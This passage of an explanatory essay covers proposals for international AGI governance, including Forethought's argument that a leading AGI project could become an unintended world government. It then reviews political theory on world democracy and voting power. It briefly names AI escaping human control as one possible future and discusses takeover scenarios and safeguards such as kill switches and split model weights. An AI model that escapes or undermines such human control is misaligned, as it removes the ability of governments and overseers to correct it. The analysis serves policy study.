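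Some campaigners want more than this. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on prohibitions with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* reports that one of its supporters, Niki Iliadis of the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, said an independent global institution "with teeth" would eventually have to define, monitor and enforce the limits. A body that writes its own rules and punishes those who break them would have two of a government's main powers, even if it dealt only with AI. AI is also a much broader subject than chemical weapons, because companies, armies and hospitals all use it.

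The hardest problem for a narrow treaty is technical progress. Miotti concedes that superintelligence may need far fewer resources within a few years, which could make monitoring impossible. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Even if it halved only once a year from now on, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 10²¹ in ten years, which a single H100 chip could in principle perform in less than two weeks. Inspectors who had been watching a few hundred data centres would then have to look for individual machines.

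MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by banning research that makes training more efficient. But research happens in people's heads and on ordinary computers, so the authority would have to monitor what scientists study, publish and say to one another. Either way, the treaty would move from inspecting factories towards watching people, the kind of policing Bostrom described. The treaty could stay narrow for as long as dangerous AI requires huge facilities, which might be long enough for safety research to succeed. Nobody knows whether it would be, and the scientists' statement leaves open who would decide that the conditions for lifting the ban had been met.

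Rejecting a treaty would not rule out a one-world state. Some writers think an AI race could produce one, if a single company or country gained a large enough lead to impose its will on the rest. Some propose that states avoid the race by building AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do nearly all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people) together. This joint project would need a common authority too.

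## How a lead in AI could turn one project into a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that an AI race could produce a world government that nobody set out to create. Forethought, a research group that studies how societies could prepare for advanced AI, published the paper. Their conclusions are tentative, and Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further. They also describe futures in which no such government appears, because competitors catch up, countries coordinate or AI escapes human control. But they think an unintended world government is likely enough that anyone designing the first AGI project should plan for it.

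### The argument

MacAskill and Hadshar assume that alignment works, so an AGI would pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers write these goals into a document called a constitution or model specification. Somebody has to approve the text, interpret unclear passages and decide on changes. The most obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the first AGI and every later system the project built.

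The next step is a fast rise from AGI to superintelligence, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. The project could run many copies of an AGI at once as AI researchers. Their discoveries would lead to better AI researchers, which would make the next discoveries sooner. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the computation in the largest AI training runs grows about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms make that computation go about three times further each year, and improvements after training add perhaps another factor of three. The best models therefore improve as if their training computation grew more than thirtyfold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect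 a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The project could then turn superintelligence into a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. They call this speculative.

Finally, nobody else acts in time. For a while, the project alone would determine what happened to the world. It could choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models. MacAskill and Hadshar think this outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers.

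*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. Two other groups of experts disagree. One expects people to lose control of superintelligence, so no board would be in charge of it. The other expects AI to take over much human work without giving any country an unbeatable weapon. Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's four authors, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper presents his side's view as one of the three doctrines.

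### Why a company is less likely to succeed

A company starts with far less military power than its government, which can also monitor it. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that once a company was clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government would take control of it or threaten to.

Government intervention depends on officials noticing in time that AI progress is accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper that models AI research mathematically, suggests that progress can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. A government that waited for obvious signs might therefore intervene late.

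A state that ran its own project would have no government above it. Other countries could still demand access to its models by threatening war or withholding equipment for making advanced chips. A coalition would be harder to stop, since it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could include the whole chip supply chain. By this reasoning, a coalition is more likely than a single country to become a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar still recommend a coalition because they think it would be much less likely to turn into a dictatorship.

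### How Forethought would design the project

MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the scenario makes certain features more desirable than they would otherwise be. They leave open whether those features are best overall.

The two authors want governments rather than companies to lead the project. Company boards weren't designed to exercise political power, and a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to large shareholders, who are a small part of society. Both authors also expect that a government would take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies. They accept that governments face fewer checks than companies do and might handle the safety risks less competently.

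Some argue that several governments should share control of the project, and support this with a simple calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders would have to agree before the project could become an autocracy, the chance that all four have such ambitions is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. But this calculation assumes the four leaders are independent. The same political mood can bring similar leaders to power in several countries, and one leader can bribe or threaten another, so the real risk would be higher.

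The coalition they have in mind is made up of democracies. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fear that pushing for one could lead it to go ahead alone. They also think that including everyone would add fairly little. Replacing one ruler with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to the world's 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. The billions of people excluded could fairly object that this ratio is a poor measure of what they would lose.

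One controversial argument is that a global democracy might favour authoritarian rule. The evidence cited is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

The figures appear to come from a 2023 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew's summary instead gives a median of 31% across all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population, which would give India about two-fifths of the weight. People can also think a strong leader would be a good way to govern without wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked people what would improve democracy in their country, very few proposed replacing it, and even in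 Greece, Israel and Spain the figure was 1%. These results don't show how a world electorate would vote.

MacAskill and Hadshar make three more recommendations:

- **Interim terms.** Members would agree in advance to renegotiate after some years. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people may do it better after more thought and with the help of AGI.
- **Fixed and weighted votes.** With one vote per person, a country could gain power by raising its population quickly, perhaps with digital citizens or artificial wombs. With one vote per country, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed weights could become badly out of date.
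- **Guarantees to outsiders.** Countries outside the project would share in the benefits and receive credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

### The Intelsat precedent

Their model is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history.

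In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned a satellite system mainly for rich countries. The US government wanted one that would also reach developing countries and win them over. In 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to build it with other nations. The government avoided the UN because it feared the Soviets would cause delays and expected demands for one vote per country. It negotiated instead with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed interim agreements in 1964.

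Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. Limits on new members' votes prevented its share from falling below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, however, it also needed 12.5% from other members, and so at least some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

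Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans had accepted American control on condition that the members would renegotiate later, when they expected to have more bargaining power. They did, and the definitive agreements, in force from 1973, limited the American share to 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and it became a private company in 2001.

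The renegotiation is the least reassuring part of the precedent, because the American technical lead was shrinking and the United States had always needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone's cooperation. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows. They also leave open whether anyone could enforce a commitment against a member with such an advantage.

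### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill drafts a treaty based on this precedent. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, so that China would be more willing to join later.

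| | Intelsat, 1964 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, with a floor of 50.5% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% in some cases | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who builds the technology | Companies under contract | One or more AI companies under contract |
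| Limit on the interim terms | New agreements in force from 1973 | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes first |

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan in which other countries would have real influence over a small number of important decisions, including the AI's constitution, the release of models, treaty amendments and enforcement. The United States would decide the rest, which makes the plan easier for Washington to accept.

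The 0.16% calculation does not apply to ordinary decisions, since one government could make those alone. Important decisions would require the support of six of the nine founders and two-thirds of the votes, but the voting requirement may be weaker than it seems. Companies could buy some of the 23% of shares on offer to later members, but would have no votes. If they bought all 23% and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%. That would exceed two-thirds, so the consent of the other founders would be the only remaining check on it.

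MacAskill adds physical safeguards, mostly against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could shut them down. The project would split the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, among the founders, and no one could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would have to work even if a government had superintelligent help to get round them, which it might. A group inside the project could also try to seize it.

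Countries outside the project could join or remain in "good standing" by not training models with more than 10²⁷ calculations (a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft) without permission. In return they would receive some profits, access to certain models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The project would decide who was in good standing, so outsiders would have no independent judge.

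MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share costs and secure its supply of chips and researchers. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a rival project. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. The current US administration has rejected much weaker international controls.

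### How long AI leads last

So far, no company has stayed ahead for long in public rankings. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the second-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The rankings so far give little support to the prediction in an Anthropic pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds.

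Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly a capability spreads beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI found that in 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index; its earlier estimate was three months. The gap is wider in hacking and other cyber skills, which matter more for an attack on a rival. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put this gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

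National leads in AI have lasted longer than company leads. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. An American government project that combined the leading companies would start with the whole national lead. It would widen that lead if it paid for training runs three or ten times larger than companies could afford, as MacAskill proposes.

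These figures compare only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than any ranking shows. MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario is also about a future in which AI does the research, so short leads today don't rule it out.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change around April 2024. The acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Those are ordinary research advances, so the acceleration does not show that AI had begun to improve itself.

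Developers report signs of that too. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. According to a later Anthropic post, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. The shares of code written and work led under human supervision also do not measure how much faster the research as a whole goes.

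Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They mean a speed-up that continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Their basic condition is:

a + b × c > 1

All three symbols are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The effect of past improvements in algorithms on the rate of new ones is a, the effect of AI capability on that rate is b, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability is c. In most industries a is well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find, so AI has to make up the difference. If a were 0.4 and c were 0.5, b would have to be above 1.2.

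The economists estimate that for AI development to accelerate by itself, each extra point of capability on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The gains engineers report suggest that the increase per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising and could pass it soon. The calculation is rough, and shortages of data, human judgement or chips for experiments could hold progress back.

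A lead would matter even below the threshold. If each point makes research 9% more productive, an 8-point lead would make a lab's research about twice as productive (1.09⁸ ≈ 2) as that of a lab with only the best open-weight model.

However, an acceleration might not be limited to one project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. If that happened, several projects could advance together, without producing the single winner in MacAskill and Hadshar's argument.

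### What a four-month lead is worth

The size of a lead depends on how fast the leader is improving. If L is the rival's lag and d is the time in which the leader's capability doubles, the leader is ahead by:

2^(L/d)

Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a project four months ahead of its rival has AI that can complete tasks twice as long. Suppose the leader then automates its research and starts doubling every half month. Four months later, when the rival reaches the level the leader had when it automated, the leader has doubled eight times and its AI can complete tasks 256 times as long as the rival's can.

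| Rival's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month | Every half-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 months (about seven weeks) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 | 16,384 |

The ratio would keep growing if the rival never automated its own research. If the leader ran short of chips or ideas, the rival could catch up and the ratio would shrink. By this calculation, a lead of a few months could become enormous, but only if doubling times fall by a factor of four or more and stay that short for months.

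Even a ratio of 256 would not mean 256 times as much military or political power. The size of a lead depends on what one measures. A four-month lead is a factor of 2 in the length of tasks, but a factor of about 3 at the thirtyfold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. On Epoch's index, it is a difference of 8 points. None of these figures translates into a number of aircraft or soldiers. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that economies need. AI could improve very quickly at narrow capabilities without improving nearly as much at broad ones.

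Weapons also take time to build. A superintelligence might design a better drone in an afternoon, but the project would still need factories, metal and electricity to make a million of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be slower wherever it depends on slow or expensive experiments.

A rival can also resist the leader without matching it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not make Stalin accept the Baruch Plan. Today a country with a few dozen nuclear weapons that could survive an attack can deter a much stronger one. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to remove this protection through better missile defences or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's weapons before it can use them. If they are right, a small lead in the right skill could matter more than a huge lead in general ability. No one has shown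 that either method would work against a major nuclear power, and a leader that wrongly relied on one could lose its own cities.

A rival government that expected to be 256 times behind in four months would have a strong reason to act while it was behind by a factor of 2, by stealing the model weights or attacking the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar's guarantees to outsiders are meant to prevent this, and rival governments would have to believe them before the project was strong enough to break them.

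## What happens to democracy at world scale

None of the routes described so far guarantees a democratic world authority. If one were democratic, a Danish voter, who now shares her country's elections with about four million other people, would share a world election with perhaps five billion. She would lose influence over anything her parliament handed to the world body, but would gain a vote on matters that the American and Chinese governments now decide without her.

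### The case for a democratic world government

In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2019) starts from problems that no state can solve alone, such as war and global warming. Every country gains when greenhouse gas emissions fall, but each does best if the others pay for the cuts. A government that put the world's interests ahead of its own voters' would probably lose the next election. Tännsjö calls this a tragedy of the commons and argues that only a law binding on everyone can end it. Each country could then accept its share of the cost without fearing that the others would avoid theirs. He wants the world's people to elect a parliament, which would choose the government that makes such laws and hold it to account.

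Ilya Somin, an American law professor, disagrees in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's emissions, so he thinks an agreement among them would be enough. He argues that each has a reason to comply because it is so large that the deal would collapse if it cheated. He points to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a voluntary treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The record on climate is less encouraging, since the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and the United States left it for the second time in January 2026. Somin would reply that honest disagreement would persist under a world government. If most Americans opposed a climate law, the government would have to impose it on them or give way.

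In *Global Government Revisited* (2017), the political theorist Luis Cabrera argues from individual rights. He estimates that 1.5 billion people lack adequate food, shelter, schooling, health care or other necessities, and argues that a world of separate states will go on neglecting them because leaders depend on their own voters and elites. Most people also think a government's main duty is to its own population, so one that gave a large part of its budget to foreigners could seem to be failing at its job. And people judge their own country's conduct too kindly. John Locke and James Madison argued similarly that individuals need a government to settle their disputes because nobody judges their own case fairly.

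Some philosophers reply that citizens owe more to each other because they pay taxes and make sacrifices together. Cabrera finds this circular, because people share these burdens with their compatriots as a result of where past rulers drew the borders, so the sharing cannot show that the borders were fair. He also does not accept that a world court would threaten national cultures. Activists for India's Dalits, whom higher castes once called untouchable, have taken their complaints to the UN, the European Parliament and the US Congress, and Hindu nationalists call them puppets of the West. Cabrera answers that objections made in the name of a national culture usually come from one group claiming to speak for everybody in the country.

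The most detailed proposal is Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* (2024), which describes a federal world government with directly elected representatives. National and local governments would make most decisions. Any population could join if it chose its representatives to the republic in free and fair elections, and the republic would need enough resources to protect its members from outsiders.

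Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in seventeen countries and found majorities for a democratic world government in all of them except the United States, as Koenig-Archibugi reports in Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*. But support is much lower when pollsters mention giving up national independence than when they say that countries cannot solve problems alone, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Book review*. Since a world government would involve both, we can't tell from either version of the question how people would vote after a long campaign.

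### Despotism first

Tännsjö once hoped to reach global democracy gradually. The UN would create an elected assembly, and countries with safe borders would place their forces under the Security Council in return for security guarantees. He now thinks the plan was naïve and that climate change leaves too little time for it. As a last resort, he wants the members of the Security Council to seize power together during a climate disaster, with the support of popular movements. They would govern without elections, deal only with the climate, and allow no country to secede. He expects them to offer democracy later, because people will not accept heavy sacrifices imposed by rulers they did not choose.

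It is hard to see how the takeover could happen, because the Council's members are diplomats who command no armies. Moscow or Washington would quickly dismiss an ambassador who defied it. Tännsjö's proposal therefore needs at least tacit support from the same governments that could not agree on a climate treaty.

The later move to democracy is doubtful too. Tännsjö relies on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued in 2010 that rulers become answerable to more people over time and hardly ever to fewer. But the V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems each year, has recently found more than twice as many countries moving away from democracy as towards it. Erman (2025) points out that Tännsjö describes the project as a hope and an exercise in imagination, and she offers her reply in the same spirit.

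### Kant's "soulless despotism"

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant feared that a world state would become a tyranny. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush what was good in people and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred many separate states, even though they might fight. Yet he also wrote that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic. Because states did not want this, he settled for a voluntary league that would keep the peace without power to coerce its members.

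Scholars disagree about whether Kant objected to every world state or only to one created by force. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, takes the second view. In the 1780s Kant thought that states could be pushed into a federation much as individuals may be pushed into a state. He later distinguished the two cases. People who live without government have no laws to lose, so even a bad state is an improvement. But states already have laws, and a powerful state that forced others into a union could destroy the institutions through which their citizens govern themselves. Forcing them would be wrong even if the union promised better government, because it would take the decision away from those citizens. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant kept a voluntary world federation as his ideal and saw the league as a step towards it.

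Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, objects that how a state began does not decide whether it is despotic. Kant accepted that most states began in violence but thought they could still reform. He defined despotism as rule in which whoever carries out the laws can also make and change them at will. He expected citizens to push their rulers to reform by arguing about public affairs. Fang sees two reasons why this would fail in a world state. Its business would be too remote from most people's lives to keep them interested, and its rulers would have no foreign rivals, so they would not need the wealth that comes from leaving people free to trade and think.

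Fang's reading fits the "soulless despotism" passage better, because in it Kant blamed the size of the territory. In a 1793 essay he also mentioned states that had grown too large and become despotic. Kleingeld better explains why Kant went on calling a world republic the ideal. If Kant feared only conquest, his objection would not apply to a world government that every people had freely joined, but if he feared size, it would apply despite their consent.

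Tännsjö answers that a world government should not legislate on subjects where distant laws do not work. This may solve the problem of ineffective laws, but it does not address Fang's point about rulers who face no competition.

### Whether a world democracy would last

Koenig-Archibugi tried to test the fear of tyranny with data. He took most of the world's countries over 120 years and used a machine-learning method called lasso to select the factors that best predicted how long democracy survived. The candidates included income, inequality, religion and language. He then entered the figures for the whole world, as if it were one country. The predicted chance that it would stay democratic was fairly high, and close to the average for countries that had been democracies at some point since 1900.

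This is useful evidence against the claim that a diverse and unequal world state would be bound to fail, but weaker evidence that one would be safe. The average includes Germany's Weimar Republic, which lasted fourteen years. India, the most populous country in the data, has less than a fifth of the world's people. Every democracy in the data also had other countries around it, so their histories can't show how long a democracy would last without an outside world. When democracy failed in Germany, foreign armies eventually overthrew the dictatorship.

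Somin illustrates the risk with a world democracy that has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and puts the danger over a century at 37%. That is actually the chance that the democracy survives for 100 years (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the chance that it becomes a dictatorship is 63%. The 1% is only an assumption, and the yearly risk would probably decline once the democracy had lasted for decades. But Somin thinks the risk could be higher than 1%, because most of the population would have little or no experience of living in a democracy.

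### What a larger unit can do, and what a citizen can

Until the eighteenth century, most people who thought about popular government believed it could work only in a small place such as a city-state. Dahl (1999) notes that Rome kept the institutions of a city long after it had conquered an empire, although few of its citizens could travel there to vote. Representation removed this obstacle, because people who elect a parliament do not have to gather in one place. Large democracies such as the United States then proved the old belief wrong, which is a reason to be careful about calling a world democracy impossible.

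But Robert Dahl also thought that, although a larger political unit can handle problems that a smaller one cannot, each citizen has less influence over what it does. He described this dilemma in a 1994 article about the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. In *On Democracy* (1998), he illustrated it with speaking time. If each of 100 villagers speaks for ten minutes, the meeting takes about 17 hours. If five million citizens each spoke for that long, a meeting held eight hours a day, every day, would take 285 years. With five billion, it would take 285,000. Nearly everyone in a large democracy therefore has to listen while a few people speak for them.

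Dahl and Edward Tufte had concluded in *Size and Democracy* (1973) that no single size is best for every purpose. People need governments of several sizes, such as a town to run parks and a country to run an army. Dahl doubted that democracy could keep extending to larger units, and in *Can international organizations be democratic?* he argued that it could not extend to international organizations. Citizens have little control over foreign policy even in old democracies, and he expected them to have less over officials who bargain abroad on subjects that few people follow. Other political scientists reply that international bodies can help democracy at home, for instance by protecting minorities or by making it harder for one industry to capture a government. Røiseland and Vabo, who study municipalities, question the trade-off. They argue that it holds mainly for elected institutions and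 matters less where residents take part in governing through networks. It is unclear whether such networks could work among billions of people.

### Rodrik's trilemma

The economist Dani Rodrik asks what kind of world economy a democracy can join. He argued in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011) that a country can have only two of three things: deep economic integration, national self-government and democracy. Trade is not free just because tariffs are zero. Companies also face different rules on food, banks and labour in each country, and removing these differences means taking decisions away from somebody. This leaves three combinations:

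- Deep integration and national governments, without much democracy. Governments adopt whatever rules investors and trading partners want, even if their voters object. The journalist Thomas Friedman called this the "golden straitjacket", and Greece in 2015 came close to it.
- Deep integration and democracy, without much national self-government. Voters choose common rules through a world federation.
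- National self-government and democracy, with less integration. Countries trade a great deal but keep the right to differ, as they did for about 25 years after the Second World War.

Rodrik would rather limit economic integration than give up national democracy. The EU, for example, bans meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 judges at the World Trade Organization ruled that the ban lacked a proper scientific basis. European governments kept it because their voters did not want the meat, and the United States responded with tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The parliament of a world federation would have to choose one rule for both Europeans and Americans. Rodrik thinks countries disagree about too many such things for the benefits of common rules to outweigh the drawbacks.

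The trilemma is less strict than it sounds, because countries can have more or less economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy. Joshua Aizenman and Hiro Ito (2020) scored 139 countries on all three from 1975 to 2016. They found the expected trade-off among developing countries. Among rich countries, they found a trade-off only between integration and sovereignty, while democracy stayed high. Denmark and the Netherlands trade far more than the United States relative to their size and have kept their elections, although as EU members they have shared a good deal of sovereignty. The trilemma therefore describes pressures on governments, but it does not show that a democracy with an open economy must eventually join a world federation.

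### What one vote is worth

The British mathematician Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 how likely a single vote is to decide the result. Suppose that N other people vote yes or no. One more vote decides the matter only if they split equally. Penrose assumed that each of them was as likely to vote yes as no, like someone tossing a coin. With four other voters there are sixteen possible patterns of votes, and six of them are 2–2 splits, so the chance is 6/16, or 37.5%. For large numbers the chance is about:

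√(2/(πN))

If every other voter is equally likely to choose either of two candidates, the chance that one vote decides the election is about 1 in 2,800 with 5 million other voters and about 1 in 89,000 with 5 billion. The electorate is a thousand times larger, but the chance falls only by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000.

Penrose's formula makes the strong assumptions that there are only two options, that voters don't influence each other, and that the public as a whole leans neither way. If each voter had a 51% chance of voting yes, the probability of a tie among 5 million voters would have more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. In reality, nobody knows in advance exactly how the public leans. If the underlying support for yes is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance that one voter decides the outcome among N voters is about 5/N.

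| Other voters | Penrose's formula | With uncertain public support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 billion | 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi (2004) tested the formula against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly in proportion as the number of voters rises, as in the last column. A vote in a world election would then be a thousandth as likely to be decisive as a vote in a country of 5 million voters.

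But a world vote also decides more. A small country's climate law covers perhaps a thousandth of the world's emissions, and a world law would cover all of them. If a voter's chance of deciding the outcome falls in proportion to the number of voters, the smaller chance and the law's wider reach cancel out. On Penrose's formula, a citizen's influence over the climate would be about 32 times greater. Their influence over schools or parking would only fall, because a world parking law could do no more for a Danish town than a Danish law could. This is the best argument for moving only decisions whose effects cross borders to the world level.

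### Ignorance and emigration

Somin argues that because a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive, people have little reason to study politics and most stay ignorant of it, which he calls rational. Many Americans cannot name the three branches of their own government. He doubts that they would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese, or that Africans or Chinese would understand theirs.

A larger electorate would probably give voters only slightly less reason to inform themselves. A voter with a one in a million chance of deciding an election already has no practical reason to read the budget, and a one in a billion chance is hardly worse. Distance and complexity matter more. Elections to the European Parliament, which makes law for about 450 million people, had a turnout of only 51% in 2024, lower than most national elections in Europe. But people often vote out of duty or to support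 their side, with no thought of changing the result, and they might do the same in a world election.

Somin's stronger point is that emigration, which he calls "foot voting", works better than voting at the ballot box, because people who move get the government they chose and so take the trouble to inform themselves. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest in. Governments also have to compete for workers and businesses. A world government would face neither emigration nor competition, which is close to Bostrom's worry about a singleton.

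Few people can use this freedom today, though. By the UN's count, about 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, less than 4% of the world's population, and rich countries turn away many people who want to move there. Cabrera wants a world government partly because it could open these borders. Somin admits that it might, and that people could then choose among national and regional governments on whatever subjects those governments still controlled. He also warns that many states restrict movement within their borders. China, for example, has long tied access to schools and health care to where a person's household is registered. A world government would therefore give people more choice between local governments only if it guaranteed free movement, and it would give them no way to escape its laws.

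### How a world body could count votes

The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. Tuvalu has about 9,500 people and India about 1.47 billion, so a Tuvaluan has roughly 155,000 times as much representation as an Indian. The 97 least populous members could pass an ordinary resolution with less than 4% of the world's people. This inequality does little harm while most resolutions are only recommendations, but it would be hard to defend in a body that taxed people.

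One person, one vote would treat individuals equally, but seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) contain just over half of the world's 8.3 billion people. Their citizens would not all vote the same way if they elected a parliament directly. Koenig-Archibugi expects direct election to help minorities, because an organisation of governments represents only whoever is in office, while a world parliament would also include members of each country's opposition, who could find allies abroad. The book's critics fear that some peoples would lose every vote, but he replies that there is little evidence for such permanent minorities.

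The larger difficulty is that many people cannot vote freely. V-Dem classes roughly half the countries it rates as autocracies, and about 6 billion people, nearly three-quarters of the world's population, live in them. If governments appointed the delegates, autocrats would control about half the votes if each state had one, and nearly three-quarters if votes were allotted by population. India makes up almost a quarter of the 6 billion. V-Dem has called it an "electoral autocracy" since 2018, but the Indian government rejects the label, and Indians have voted out governments many times. People who live under autocracy do not necessarily support it, so a free world election might produce a democratic majority. But the Chinese and Russian governments would have to admit independent election officials. Koenig-Archibugi's rule on free elections would keep such countries out until they changed.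 The coalition of democracies that Forethought prefers would avoid the problem by leaving them out from the start.

Weighted voting falls between these systems. The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by economic size, which favours rich countries. Penrose suggested weighting each country's vote by the square root of its population. If each country votes as a block, a citizen of a large country has less chance of deciding how the block votes, and by his formula that chance falls with the square root of the number of voters. A weight that rises at the same rate should therefore give citizens of all countries equal influence. In 2007 Poland campaigned for this system in the EU's Council under the slogan "square root or death". It would have reduced Germany's advantage, and the other governments refused. If Gelman and his colleagues are right, the refusal was justified, because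 weights should be proportional to population.

The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed averaging each country's share of the world's population, its share of UN dues, and an equal share given to every member. The table gives approximate results.

| Country | One state, one vote | One person, one vote | Square root of population | Schwartzberg's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 4.5% | 6% |
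| China | 0.5% | 17% | 4.5% | 13% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 2% | 9% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

China does best under Schwartzberg's average because it has a large population and makes large financial contributions. India would have less than half of China's share despite having more people. Each system can be justified, but each government can see in advance which one favours it, so governments are unlikely to choose neutrally.

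### Federal remedies

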